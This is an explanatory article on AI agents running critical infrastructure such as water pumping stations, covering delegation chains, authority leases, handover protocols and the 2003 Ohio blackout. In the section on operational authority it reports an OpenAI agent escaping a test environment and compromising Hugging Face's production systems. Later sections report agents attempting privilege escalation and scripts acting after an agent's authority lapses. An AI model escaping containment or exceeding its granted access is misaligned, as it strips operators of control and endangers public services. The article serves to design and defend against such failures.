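# AI control of critical infrastructure: handing over control, overload and human override

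## What it means for AI to monitor or run critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and data networks. The US definition comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, and carried over into Presidential Policy Directive 21, a 2013 White House order. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* summarizes it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly harm national security, the economy, public health or safety. Private companies make up 80 percent of US owners and operators, so companies mostly decide how far to automate.

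Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, which the US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Examples include factory controls, transport systems and office building automation. Because these systems can control physical equipment, an error in one can open a valve rather than just leave a wrong billing record that someone can correct later.

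### The control loop

A simple example is a pumping station that lifts treated water to a hilltop reservoir, from which it runs down to a town. The station has two pumps, one in use and one in reserve. A sensor measures the depth of the water in the reservoir and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller is programmed to start the pump when the depth falls to 3.0 metres and stop it when the depth reaches 4.5 metres. Its commands go to an actuator, here the motor starter, which switches the pump on or off. As the water level changes, the sensor sends new readings and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called a control loop. It uses no AI, only ordinary automation, which follows rules that an engineer wrote.

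A little arithmetic gives the time that people have when the loop breaks. The depth h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area of the reservoir.

Suppose the reservoir covers 500 square metres, the pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 100. The depth then rises by 0.2 metres an hour, and the pump takes seven and a half hours to raise it from the lower limit to the upper one. If the pump fails to start at 3.0 metres, the reservoir runs dry in 15 hours, or in five on a hot day when the town draws 300. A faulty sensor can also leave the town without water. If the sensor sticks at 4 metres, the PLC follows its rule correctly but never starts the pump.

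### Layers of control and the time each has

Other control tasks allow far less time than fifteen hours. When the pump motor short-circuits, a protective relay, which measures current and trips a circuit breaker, has to react within tens of milliseconds, before the fault burns out the motor. Relays on high-voltage lines are similarly fast, reacting within a few cycles of the alternating current, each of which lasts 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid. Automatic regulation takes seconds. The PLC slows a pump gradually to avoid a pressure surge in the pipe, and a grid's control centre sends generators new output targets every few seconds to hold the frequency steady.

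Human operators often need many minutes to respond to a change. At K-water, South Korea's state water company, operators who adjust chemical doses by hand test the water in a laboratory, consult a reference table and set the dose. Their response to a sudden change in the river water takes more than half an hour, according to the company's slides, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025).

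Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort these activities into levels, from field devices up to business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI is typically used, with predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models on the business side.

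| Level | At the pumping station | Time to act | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth sensor, motor, valves | Continuous | A source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLC, protective relay | Milliseconds (relay), seconds (PLC) | Small pre-trained models that flag anomalies or balance load |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and alarms | Minutes | Early signs of equipment trouble |
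| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archive, pump schedules | Hours to days | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, planning | Days to months | Language models and agents for business workflows |

The times in the table limit which actions a person can approve. Nobody can approve a relay's trip, because the motor would be ruined before anyone had read the request. At the fast levels, people control the system in advance by choosing and testing the settings. Requiring a person to approve each action only makes sense where the process leaves minutes to spare and someone is free to look.

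### Four roles and two kinds of system

"AI runs the waterworks" can describe very different arrangements. The AI system might only monitor equipment, for instance by flagging an odd vibration in a pump. It might recommend actions, such as filling the reservoir at night when electricity is cheap, and leave the operator to enter the schedule. It might prepare the command to start a pump and carry it out once the operator approves. Or it might start the pump on its own, and the operator sees on a screen that the pump has started.

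One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs approval, the pump stays as it was. Some designs give the operator a minute to object and then go ahead, and those count as acting alone, regardless of how the vendor labels them. A single product can also have different roles for different functions. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the company's public description, presents its energy management as a system that suggests operating plans and, a few lines later, as one that controls the pumps, which leaves its role unclear.

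The other distinction concerns the software itself. K-water's chemical dosing is an example of a model trained for one narrow task. Shin describes software that takes live readings of temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity and sorts the incoming water into one of ten types. It then uses a regression model, a formula fitted to past data, to predict the right dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink. Because the output is a single number, engineers can set a hard limit on it without understanding anything else about the model.

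An agent built on a language model is much less constrained. It takes in text as well as measurements, plans a series of steps, and carries them out through whatever tools its developers have connected, such as a database, a work-order form, or possibly a command to a pump. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA points out, so the same situation may produce different answers. An agent also hands over control very differently from a dosing model. The dosing model can do so only through a switch that an engineer has built around it, whereas an agent with access to other programs can write a request on the spot and send the task to one of them.

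### Where AI holds these roles in 2025 and 2026

The clearest documented case of AI acting alone is in water treatment. K-water's software runs its models every one to five minutes and then sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. The first plant to get it was Hwaseong, which has been in operation since 2022 according to *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network. Shin lists 43 metropolitan plants as established and puts the savings at about $6.8 million a year, against a project budget of $34.6 million. These are the operator's own figures, and the plant count doesn't show how many plants run all eight processes without an operator's consent. A visiting delegation from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government found the AI system in full operation at Hwaseong, with 25 employees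 still working there in two shifts, in teams of four.

Other Korean projects are at different stages. Daejeon announced full operation of automatic AI dosing at one plant from May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). Busan was only launching its project in April 2026 (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026). Language models are arriving later than narrow models. In October 2025, K-water agreed with OpenAI to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation (Bluefield Research, *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions*, 2025). In June 2026, the vendor MakinaRocks announced a joint project to add generative AI to the plants' existing autonomous system (*Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments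 using AI OS ‘Runway’*, 2026). Both are plans, so they don't show that a language model controls any valve in K-water's network.

Grid operators mostly use AI for monitoring and forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use. They forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. Another tool, meant to detect faulty data behind unusual market prices, was still in development in August 2025. The paper lists help from language models during emergencies, including advice on when to disconnect customers, only as a possibility.

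*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Idaho National Laboratory, found that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation by AI. Its main counterexample is Entergy Louisiana, where software uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing and automatically reroutes power around problems. The software has reportedly prevented 536 outages, but that figure is an estimate because a prevented outage can't be observed. Utilities also rerouted power automatically before they had machine learning, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the learned model.

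The laboratory's other prominent cases are pilots or development projects. California's grid operator was trying out an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises them for staff, so at most it makes recommendations. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, was developing a tool to shorten the 18 to 27 months it takes to study new power plants. That is planning work, far removed from operating grid equipment. Stewart and colleagues also list a Google product, Grid Aware, under autonomous grid control, but its entry in a catalogue of commercial products is not evidence that a utility has let it change the utility's protection settings.

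Utilities still use AI more to monitor infrastructure than to run it. In a survey of utilities by the consultancy Deloitte, deployments outnumbered pilots in 19 of 20 uses of AI, and the leading uses were equipment inspection, early fault detection and outage management. The systems counted as deployed in such a survey may include ones that only monitor equipment, such as a camera that detects rust.

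Automated transport does not always use AI. Driverless metro lines have run since the 1980s on signalling software that follows fixed rules, so their record provides little evidence about learned models. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published in December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes AI as becoming essential to keeping transport, the energy grid and communications safe. This claim is about whole sectors and does not establish which of the four roles a given railway or port has assigned to AI.

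Cloud operators, who rent out computing from large data centres, have long used ordinary software to restart failed machines and move work between them. *Stable, secure, and scalable*, an outlook by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a future in which AI repairs common failures by itself and people handle only new kinds. The best-known older case is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's subsidiary DeepMind had a model that recommended cooling settings to staff, and in 2018 Google announced that the system now changed the settings directly, though staff could take back control. The announcement doesn't show how Google cools its data centres today.

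Operators' presentations cannot give a complete picture of AI use in critical infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the finding that there is limited visibility of where organisations have deployed AI and how far they depend on it.

### Why the direction matters

Pendleton and colleagues are more concerned with where the use of AI in infrastructure is heading than with its current extent. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would deepen reliance on it and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the software a utility had come to rely on to restore power. As a precedent, they cite the 1990s,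 when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats that they have struggled with ever since. They consider the matter urgent because safeguards are affordable while operators are still installing the systems and may be prohibitively expensive afterwards.

The displacement of labour is a forecast, and the 25 employees at Hwaseong are slight evidence that it has not happened yet. But a headcount is not enough to tell whether those employees could still dose the water by hand at night during a flood. The argument about timing seems sound to me. An operator can easily decide who may control a pump before the software is in place, but the decision becomes difficult once the plant depends on that software.

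Suppose an AI system runs the pumping station and forty others like it, and a storm cuts some of its data links while many alarms arrive over the rest. May it pass control of the pumps to another system, and who is then responsible for the result? What happens to the town's water if the AI system, or the operator it asks for help, has too much work to finish in time?

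## Operational authority and the ways it can be passed on

Operational authority is the permission and the technical ability to issue commands that change the state of an infrastructure system. At a pumping station, for example, whoever holds it can start or stop the pump. An operator whose control screen has lost its data link still has permission to start the pump but can't do so, while an intruder on the network can start it without permission.

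AI systems can gain access without permission, as an intruder does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, without a human directing each step. A list of permissions therefore does not fully show who can command the equipment.

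### Task, authority, responsibility and accountability

A task is the work to be done, such as keeping the reservoir between 3.0 and 4.5 metres. Responsibility is the duty to see that someone does it properly, and accountability is the obligation to answer for the result and bear the consequences. When one person runs a pump by hand, that person usually has all of these, but automation separates them. Suppose a utility buys an AI service that works out the best hours for pumping, and the shift operator types those hours into the PLC. The AI service has the task of scheduling. The operator and the PLC have operational authority because only they can start the pump. The shift supervisor is responsible for the night's supply, and the company is accountable to the regulator and the town.

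Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, document a similar split between task and authority in a healthcare business. A woman without formal training in software engineering had AI agents write and review the company's software, but no change went live until she approved it. However, a monitor that could act on its own mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. This is a single case, and the business is very different from a waterworks, but a utility could make the same mistake by giving a "monitoring" system the power to restart pumps.

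People can also have responsibility without enough authority. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calls this a responsibility-authority double bind. A night operator who must keep the reservoir full but has no switch to bypass the AI system is in this position. Adding the switch may not be enough, because a person can have formal authority over a system that is too fast or complex for them to control.

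Accountability is the hardest of the four to pass to a machine. DeBardeleben argues that an operator who hides a fault knows beforehand that they are risking their career, whereas an AI system has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but it doesn't bear consequences as an employee does. An obvious objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and society manages by holding its makers and users accountable. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but adds that a company's liability affects what the system does only if the company has built limits into it in advance. CISA's guidance likewise leaves owners and operators to manage the risks of AI in operational technology.

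### Five acts that people call delegation

Engineers and vendors use "delegation" for several kinds of events. Strictly, delegation means giving another system a task and some authority to carry it out, while remaining accountable for the task. The table sorts the events by who can command the pump afterwards and who can undo the change.

| Act | Example | Who can command the pump afterwards | Who can take that power back |
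|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | An agent runs a program that calculates the cheapest pumping hours | The agent, as before | No power has moved; an engineer can disconnect the tool |
| Assigning a sub-task | An agent has a second agent test the reserve pump | The first agent, and the second within set limits | The first agent, or whoever gave it its authority |
| Handover | An agent passes the station to a regional control centre | The control centre | Whoever the utility named in advance, possibly not the agent |
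| Failover | The PLC fails and a standby PLC takes over | The standby PLC | The operator, or a preset rule that restores the main PLC |
| Escalation | An agent asks the operator what to do about a doubtful sensor | The agent until the operator takes over, then the operator | The operator, who can return control or keep it |

Using a tool and assigning a sub-task are easy to confuse. When an agent uses a calculator, it gets a number back and decides what to do with it. If the "tool" is another agent that can choose when to start a pump, calling it assigns a sub-task along with the authority to make that choice, even if the software lists it as a tool. An agent can also assign a sub-task without passing on any authority, as when it asks another agent to forecast demand.

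In a handover, one side gives up control to the other, so both must agree on when it passes, which the next section covers. In a failover, the failed controller often can't coordinate the transfer, so engineers must choose its replacement beforehand. Escalation by itself only sends the operator a request. If an agent running a pump escalates while the operator is away from the desk, the agent still controls the pump, so someone must decide in advance what it may do while it waits.

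### The framework of Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind proposed a general framework for delegation between people and AI agents. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, and says it involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also includes clear roles and limits, clarity about the intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust.

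Under the framework's "transfer of accountability", each party answers for everything it accepted, including work it passed on, so accountability accumulates along the chain of delegation. If a planning company's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, and the third makes a costly mistake, the planning company holds the second agent's side liable. That side can then seek compensation from the third.

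The paper lists eleven features of a task that bear on whether and how to delegate it. Three matter most for infrastructure:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.

Filling the reservoir an hour early scores well on all three. Little depends on it, the town soon uses the extra water, and the depth sensor shows the result within minutes. Setting a chemical dose is much riskier to delegate. A wrong dose can harm people, nobody can recall the water once it reaches their taps, and a laboratory test may come too late. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegating agent keep splitting a task until it can check the result of each part. If a reversible sub-task fails, the agent may reassign it automatically. If an irreversible and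 critical one fails, the agent should stop the work at once or call a human. This advice needs adapting for infrastructure, because stopping can itself do harm. For example, the reservoir can run dry if a pump stops.

The framework borrows the term "span of control" from the study of human organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Here it means the number of agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. The number depends on the work, and critical tasks justify closer oversight. If an operator needs three minutes to check a request, and forty stations each send one an hour, each hour's requests take two hours to check. Replacing the operator with a supervising agent raises the limit but doesn't remove it, since software also has limited computing power and time.

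The zone of indifference, another borrowed idea, is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. According to the paper, safety training and system instructions set this range in present AI systems, and a model complies with any instruction that isn't a clear violation. An unsuitable order can then pass unchallenged through a chain of agents.

Suppose a planning agent tells a scheduling agent to avoid high afternoon electricity prices. The scheduling agent turns this into an order to keep the hilltop pump off from 14:00 to 22:00, and the station agent suspends the pump's automatic start. On an ordinary day the reservoir falls from 4.5 metres to 2.9, which does no harm. On a hot day, when the town draws 300 cubic metres an hour, the reservoir runs dry at 21:30. The planning agent never checked the reservoir level, and the station agent received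 the order without being told that its only purpose was to save money.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should question an order, or ask a person to confirm it, when it is permissible but doubtful in context. They also propose "liability firebreaks" in long chains of delegation, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and get fresh authority from the human at the top. Software can accept liability only in the sense that the company behind it does.

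All this is a proposal, which the paper supports largely with research on human organisations. Some parts, such as having agents bid for tasks, suit an open market better than a utility, which would be unlikely to run an auction during a storm. The questions about criticality, reversibility and checking apply regardless of how the utility picks the recipient.

### The containment rule

The basic safeguard in a chain is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have:

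authority granted to the recipient ⊆ authority of the giver

*DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for AI agents that handle documents and data, tests whether each new grant of authority stays within the grant above it. The new grant must have a purpose that falls within the purpose of the grant above it, and it may include only data, operations and destinations which that grant includes. It must also permit fewer further delegations than the grant above it, and an agent with none left can't delegate.

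Authority over infrastructure also needs a time limit. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that in critical infrastructure an agent receive access only for the duration of the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. A lease is a grant of authority that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. In the following chain, an operator leases control to a regional agent on the evening of a storm, and two more grants follow.

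| Grant | Equipment | Commands | Purpose | Ends | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to regional agent | Pumps at ten stations | Read, start, stop, change level settings | Keep reservoirs supplied during the storm | 06:00 | 2 |
| Regional agent to station agent | Both hilltop pumps | Read, start, stop | Keep the hilltop reservoir supplied | 00:00 | 1 |
| Station agent to test agent | Hilltop reserve pump | Read, start | Test the reserve pump | 20:30 | 0 |

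The access-control software blocks the station agent from letting the test agent change the level settings, because the station agent can't change them itself. The software also rejects a grant that would last until 01:00. An attacker who takes over the test agent can use this grant only to start one pump before 20:30.

The table lets the test agent start the reserve pump but not stop it. This satisfies the containment rule, but the pump keeps running after the lease ends at 20:30, because ending a permission doesn't undo the actions it allowed. The station agent or the PLC must be ready to stop the pump.

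The software also has to check that the whole chain is still valid when an agent tries to act. In *AgentCap* (2026), another design for AI agents, the software traces the chain from the latest grant back to the original whenever a request arrives, without relying on earlier checks. If the regional agent's authority has ended, the test agent's command fails too. (Withdrawing authority down a chain raises further problems, which fall under human override.) *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff.

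A grant of authority can have other conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that applies only in certain circumstances, and delegation that several parties must approve. A utility could let an agent stop the pump only while the reservoir is above 3.5 metres, or require two operators to agree before anyone drains the reservoir.

Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warns that banning agents from delegating leads them to share credentials, so a helper that needs one command ends up with access to all of them. This seems a good reason to limit delegation rather than forbid it. However, none of these designs has much operating experience behind it. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) regards narrowing authority at each step as an intuition shared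 by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

The rule restricts only the authority that a giver passes on, and the recipient may have other authority of its own. For example, a human who answers an escalation normally has, and should have, more authority than the agent that asked.

### How a chain can obey every rule and still go wrong

In the hot-day example, every agent had permission to do what it did. The containment rule wouldn't have helped, because permission to stop a pump applies whatever the reason for stopping it. Bucci describes how the original intent is conveyed less accurately at each step when agents pass on permissions without the context behind them. The purpose field in a grant helps a little, but software that only compares labels may not distinguish "keep costs down" from "keep costs down unless the town runs short".

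Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. Stopping the pump for maintenance is harmless for a few hours, and so is opening a drain valve to flush the reservoir. Doing both at once can empty it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations. Software outside the AI model checks the list against everything the agents have done in the session. Agents further down a chain can inherit more prohibitions but can't remove any.

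Muruaga tested the system on simulated attacks against AI agents doing office work, such as handling e-mail and bank payments. It blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one set, but 39.9 percent succeeded when Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the list. In another set, 18 of 609 attacks got through, 14 of them because the harmful action was of the same type as the one the task required. Agents also completed 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points fewer of their legitimate tasks with the system in place. Muruaga says the system doesn't judge whether an allowed action is the right one.

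A waterworks that used this method would have to know its dangerous combinations in advance. Engineers already know many of them and build interlocks, simple devices that prevent one action while another is under way. Interlocks are ordinary automation, and they work equally well whether the command comes from a person or an AI system. They do not protect against a combination that nobody thought of.

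### An access-control system in cloud infrastructure

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a working system at Microsoft, where AI agents help to run the networks linking hundreds of data centres. Software checks every request an agent makes. Each agent acts on behalf of a particular person and can never exceed that person's permissions. The software also checks the service and function the agent wants to use, the values it supplies, and the circumstances of the request. For example, an action may be allowed only during an active incident. If any check fails, the software refuses the request.

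The agents can read data from network devices but can't change them. When an agent finds a fault that needs a change, it passes the job to a playbook, ordinary automation that runs a fixed sequence of steps engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and an agent can't start the approval process.

Malik and colleagues ran more than 20 agents over eight months and recorded no changes that broke the access rules. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99 percent of checks took no more than 8.1 milliseconds. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they "hallucinated" abilities they didn't have, which supports the decision to refuse anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

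The agents had no way to write to the network devices, so the count of zero unauthorised changes is mainly evidence that the barrier held, rather than evidence about the agents. The count also excludes authorised changes, such as those that would result if an agent misread a fault and chose the wrong playbook, and the study gives no count of such mistakes. The software blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected, but others may have gone undetected.

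The agents carried out only 450 operations a day. The abstract's figure of thousands a day also includes the playbooks' operations. The speed shows that checking permissions needn't slow an agent down, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's decisions were good. The software also refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, or about one a day if that rate applies to the agents' operations. Such refusals are a small nuisance in normal conditions but could be a serious problem in an emergency.

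Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of trust when one agent uses another's output. Their results therefore support keeping AI agents away from direct control of equipment much more strongly than they support using long chains of agents.

### Two hard cases

Microsoft's agents have no permission to change a device, but an agent's choice of playbook can cause a device to change. *Paradigm Regained*, a computer security paper by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it can do directly, while its authority, in the paper's wider sense, covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs.

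#### A supervisor that only changes a target

Suppose an AI supervisor can't start a pump directly but can change the reservoir depth at which the PLC starts it. The reservoir stands at 3.8 metres and the pump is off. The supervisor raises the starting level from 3.0 metres to 4.0, and the PLC starts the pump. If the supervisor instead lowers the starting level to zero, the pump won't start until the reservoir is empty. The supervisor has operational authority, even though the PLC sends every command to the motor.

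The supervisor's authority depends on the PLC. If the PLC rejects any starting level below 2.5 metres, the supervisor can't use this setting to empty the reservoir. In Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion of these terms, Alan Karp points out that a program's authority changes when the program it calls starts to behave differently, even if its permissions stay the same. An engineer who removes the PLC's limit therefore gives the supervisor more authority without changing its permissions. A utility that reviews only the supervisor's permissions would miss the change.

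Affecting the pump isn't enough to give a system operational authority, since demand forecasts and depth sensors affect it too. A reasonable test is whether the next controller automatically follows the system's output as an instruction. A forecast shown on an operator's screen doesn't meet this test. But if software converts the forecast directly into a starting level for the pump, the forecasting model has gained operational authority in practice, whatever its official role.

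#### A script that acts later

Suppose the station agent, whose lease ends at midnight, writes a program at 23:00 that will stop the pump at 03:00. If the program runs under the station computer's own account, the command will still work three hours after the agent's authority has ended. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for the general problem of valid credentials that keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended.

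The simplest answer is to treat writing the script as delegating authority to it. The containment rule then applies, so the script's authority must also end at midnight. A check of the whole chain at 03:00, as in *AgentCap*, would block the command. Unlike Microsoft's playbooks, the script has not been reviewed by an engineer, which is a reason to give it less authority.

Blocking a late command can also be unsafe. If the agent switched the pump off at 23:00 and wrote the script to switch it back on at 03:00, the same check would block the script's command and leave the pump off. On a hot night, a full reservoir would be dry by 06:30. Bucci accepts that safety-critical systems may sometimes need to continue when they can't confirm authority, provided that someone has designed and justified the exception. For the pump, it is better to leave the PLC's automatic start in place so that the town's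 water never depends on the script.

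## How control passes between systems and how the transfer fails

Switching controllers may take less than a second, but most of the work in a handover comes before and after the switch. Suppose the AI agent running the hilltop pumping station starts to lose its data link during a storm and hands control of the pumps to a regional control centre.

### The steps of a sound handover

1. Trigger. A preset condition starts the handover, such as three missing sensor readings within a minute. If the condition is too sensitive, control bounces back and forth whenever the link flickers, so engineers usually add a waiting period before control can return.
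2. Choice of recipient. The agent takes the first name on a list that the utility drew up in advance, which saves it from having to search for a recipient during a storm.
3. Check of fitness and spare capacity. The centre shows that it can read the depth sensor and reach the pumps, and it reserves capacity for one more station. Without a reservation, a centre with room for ten more stations could correctly tell each of twelve that it had room.
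4. Transfer of the current state. The agent reports that the depth is 3.4 metres and falling, that the main pump is on, that the reserve pump is in pieces for maintenance, and that a command to stop the main pump at 22:00 is still waiting. The centre compares this report with its own readings.
5. Acceptance. The centre explicitly agrees to take the pumps. Silence doesn't count.
6. Release. The agent stops sending commands, and the PLC starts accepting them from the centre instead.
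7. Confirmation. The centre sends a harmless command and checks that the pump responds. The operator's screen shows the new controller.

The agent stays in control until the release. If the centre fails the check or doesn't answer, the agent tries the next name on the list or escalates to a person.

A failover is harder than a planned handover because the failed controller can't send its state or give up control. The standby therefore needs to have a recent copy of the state already, and something else has to end the failed controller's authority.

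### One controller at a time

Each piece of equipment must take commands from only one controller at a time. Other systems may still read its sensors, and a protective relay may still trip a pump's motor, because the relay only enforces a limit and doesn't run the pump.

Lost messages make this rule hard to keep. If the agent stops controlling the pump as soon as it sends the release, and that message is lost, nobody controls the pump. If the agent instead keeps control until it gets a reply, and the reply is lost, the agent and the centre may both send commands. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve the problem, since the last message can always get lost. Engineers use three methods to deal with this and with the jolt that switching controllers can cause.

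The first is a lease. Suppose the agent holds the pump on a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. When the link fails, the renewals stop, and the lease runs out without anyone having to reach the agent. The centre waits 60 seconds, plus a few more in case the clocks differ, and then takes over. During the wait, nobody can send the pump a new command. If the pump is off on a hot day, the reservoir falls by about a centimetre a minute, which does no harm. A grid controller that must correct the frequency every few seconds couldn't wait that long, so the lease length has to suit the process.

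Leases don't stop a command already on its way. Suppose the agent sends "stop the pump" just before its lease ends, and the storm delays the message by two minutes. By then the centre has started the pump, and the old command stops it. To prevent this, the utility numbers its grants in order. The agent's commands carry the number 41 and the centre's carry 42. Once the PLC has received a command numbered 42, it rejects anything with a lower number. Software engineers call these numbers fencing tokens.

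The PLC must store the highest number in permanent memory, or it will accept old commands again after a restart. The centre should register its number with the PLC before doing anything else, because until then the PLC still accepts 41. A single source must issue the numbers. To keep that source working through a breakdown, a utility can use a group of three or five computers that issues a number only when a majority agrees. Many older PLCs can't check the numbers. A utility can put a small computer in front of them to do this, but it works only if no command can reach the PLC by another route.

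The third device, matching outputs before the switch, prevents a jolt. Suppose the station's pump can run at different speeds. The agent is running it at 70 percent of full speed, and the centre's controller would choose 40. An immediate switch could send a pressure surge through the pipe. Many controllers calculate their output as

output = K × error + stored term,

where the error is the distance from the target depth and the stored term builds up from past errors. If the reservoir is half a metre below target and K is 40 percent per metre, the first part comes to 20 percent. Engineers therefore set the stored term to 50, so that the new controller starts at exactly 70 percent and moves to its own preferred speed gradually. An agent built on a language model has no stored term to set. For such an agent, it is simpler to have the PLC limit how fast the pump speed may change, whoever sends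 the command.

### Four ways a handover can fail

| Failure | What happens at the pumping station | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in control | The agent has released the pump, but the centre never accepted it | Acceptance before release; a PLC that can run the pump alone or bring it to a safe state, a subject for the section on graceful degradation |
| Two in control | The agent starts the pump to fill the reservoir, and the centre stops it to save electricity | A PLC that accepts commands from one controller only |
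| Outdated permission | A delayed command from the agent stops the pump after the centre has started it | Numbered grants |
| A fault that travels with the handover | The centre receives the same false depth reading that misled the agent | Independent checks and a backup of a different kind |

Outdated instructions can also cause problems in cloud computing. In the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, covered in the next section, a delayed program overwrote a newer plan with an older one.

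A fault that carries over to the new controller is the hardest of the four failures to prevent, because every step of the handover can go as planned. Leases and numbered grants determine which system is in control, but they don't protect against a new controller that has the same fault as the old one. The two best-documented cases involve ordinary automation.

### The stalled alarm program in Ohio

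On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It began in Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the sequence of events in detail.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until the storage overflowed. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, because of the stalled program, a queue of data for remote terminals, or both. As programmed, the system moved all the software on that server to a standby server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed at 14:54.

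The automatic switch to the standby happened only when the server failed, 27 minutes after the alarms had stopped. It also copied everything to the standby, including the fault. A standby that restarted the alarm program from a clean state and loaded only the latest measurements might have avoided the fault, but it would have lost the alarms still waiting in the queue.

The confirmation step failed too. At 15:08 FirstEnergy's computer staff finished restarting the primary server. Their diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They hadn't told the operators about the server failures, and they didn't check with them after the restart. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by the organisation that sets North American grid reliability standards, concludes that a full test would have revealed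 the fault at 15:08. A simple test is to create an artificial alarm and see whether it reaches the operator's screen.

An alarm system that has failed silently looks the same as one with nothing to report, so the operators assumed that the grid was healthy. They discounted phone calls from neighbouring utilities that suggested otherwise. By the time an operator told the computer staff about the missing alarms, at 15:42, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down. The blackout spread shortly after 16:00.

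NERC blames the blackout on the untrimmed trees and the regional coordinator's poor diagnostic tools as well as the failed handover, and considers each of its listed causes necessary. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act, but would not have kept the lines off the trees.

The alarm program only informed people and had no operational authority, but its servers also ran the software that adjusts power plants to match demand. When both servers were down, the plants went without this control for six minutes, until a backup took over at 15:00, and then for another 13 minutes from 15:46. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no apparent harm from these gaps.

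The lesson that a running program isn't necessarily a working one applies directly to AI. A standby that waits for an AI agent to crash will not take over from one that is running but wrong. An agent built on a language model also keeps much of its state as text, such as its notes and its plan. If the agent wrongly records that the depth sensor is broken, a backup that receives its notes may ignore the sensor too. The agent should therefore pass on measurements and commands separately from its conclusions, so that the backup can check the conclusions. FirstEnergy's case doesn't show how to detect such an error. A test alarm would have exposed a program that produced nothing, but a mistaken agent may pass simple tests and keep sending plausible commands.

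### One flight plan and two identical systems

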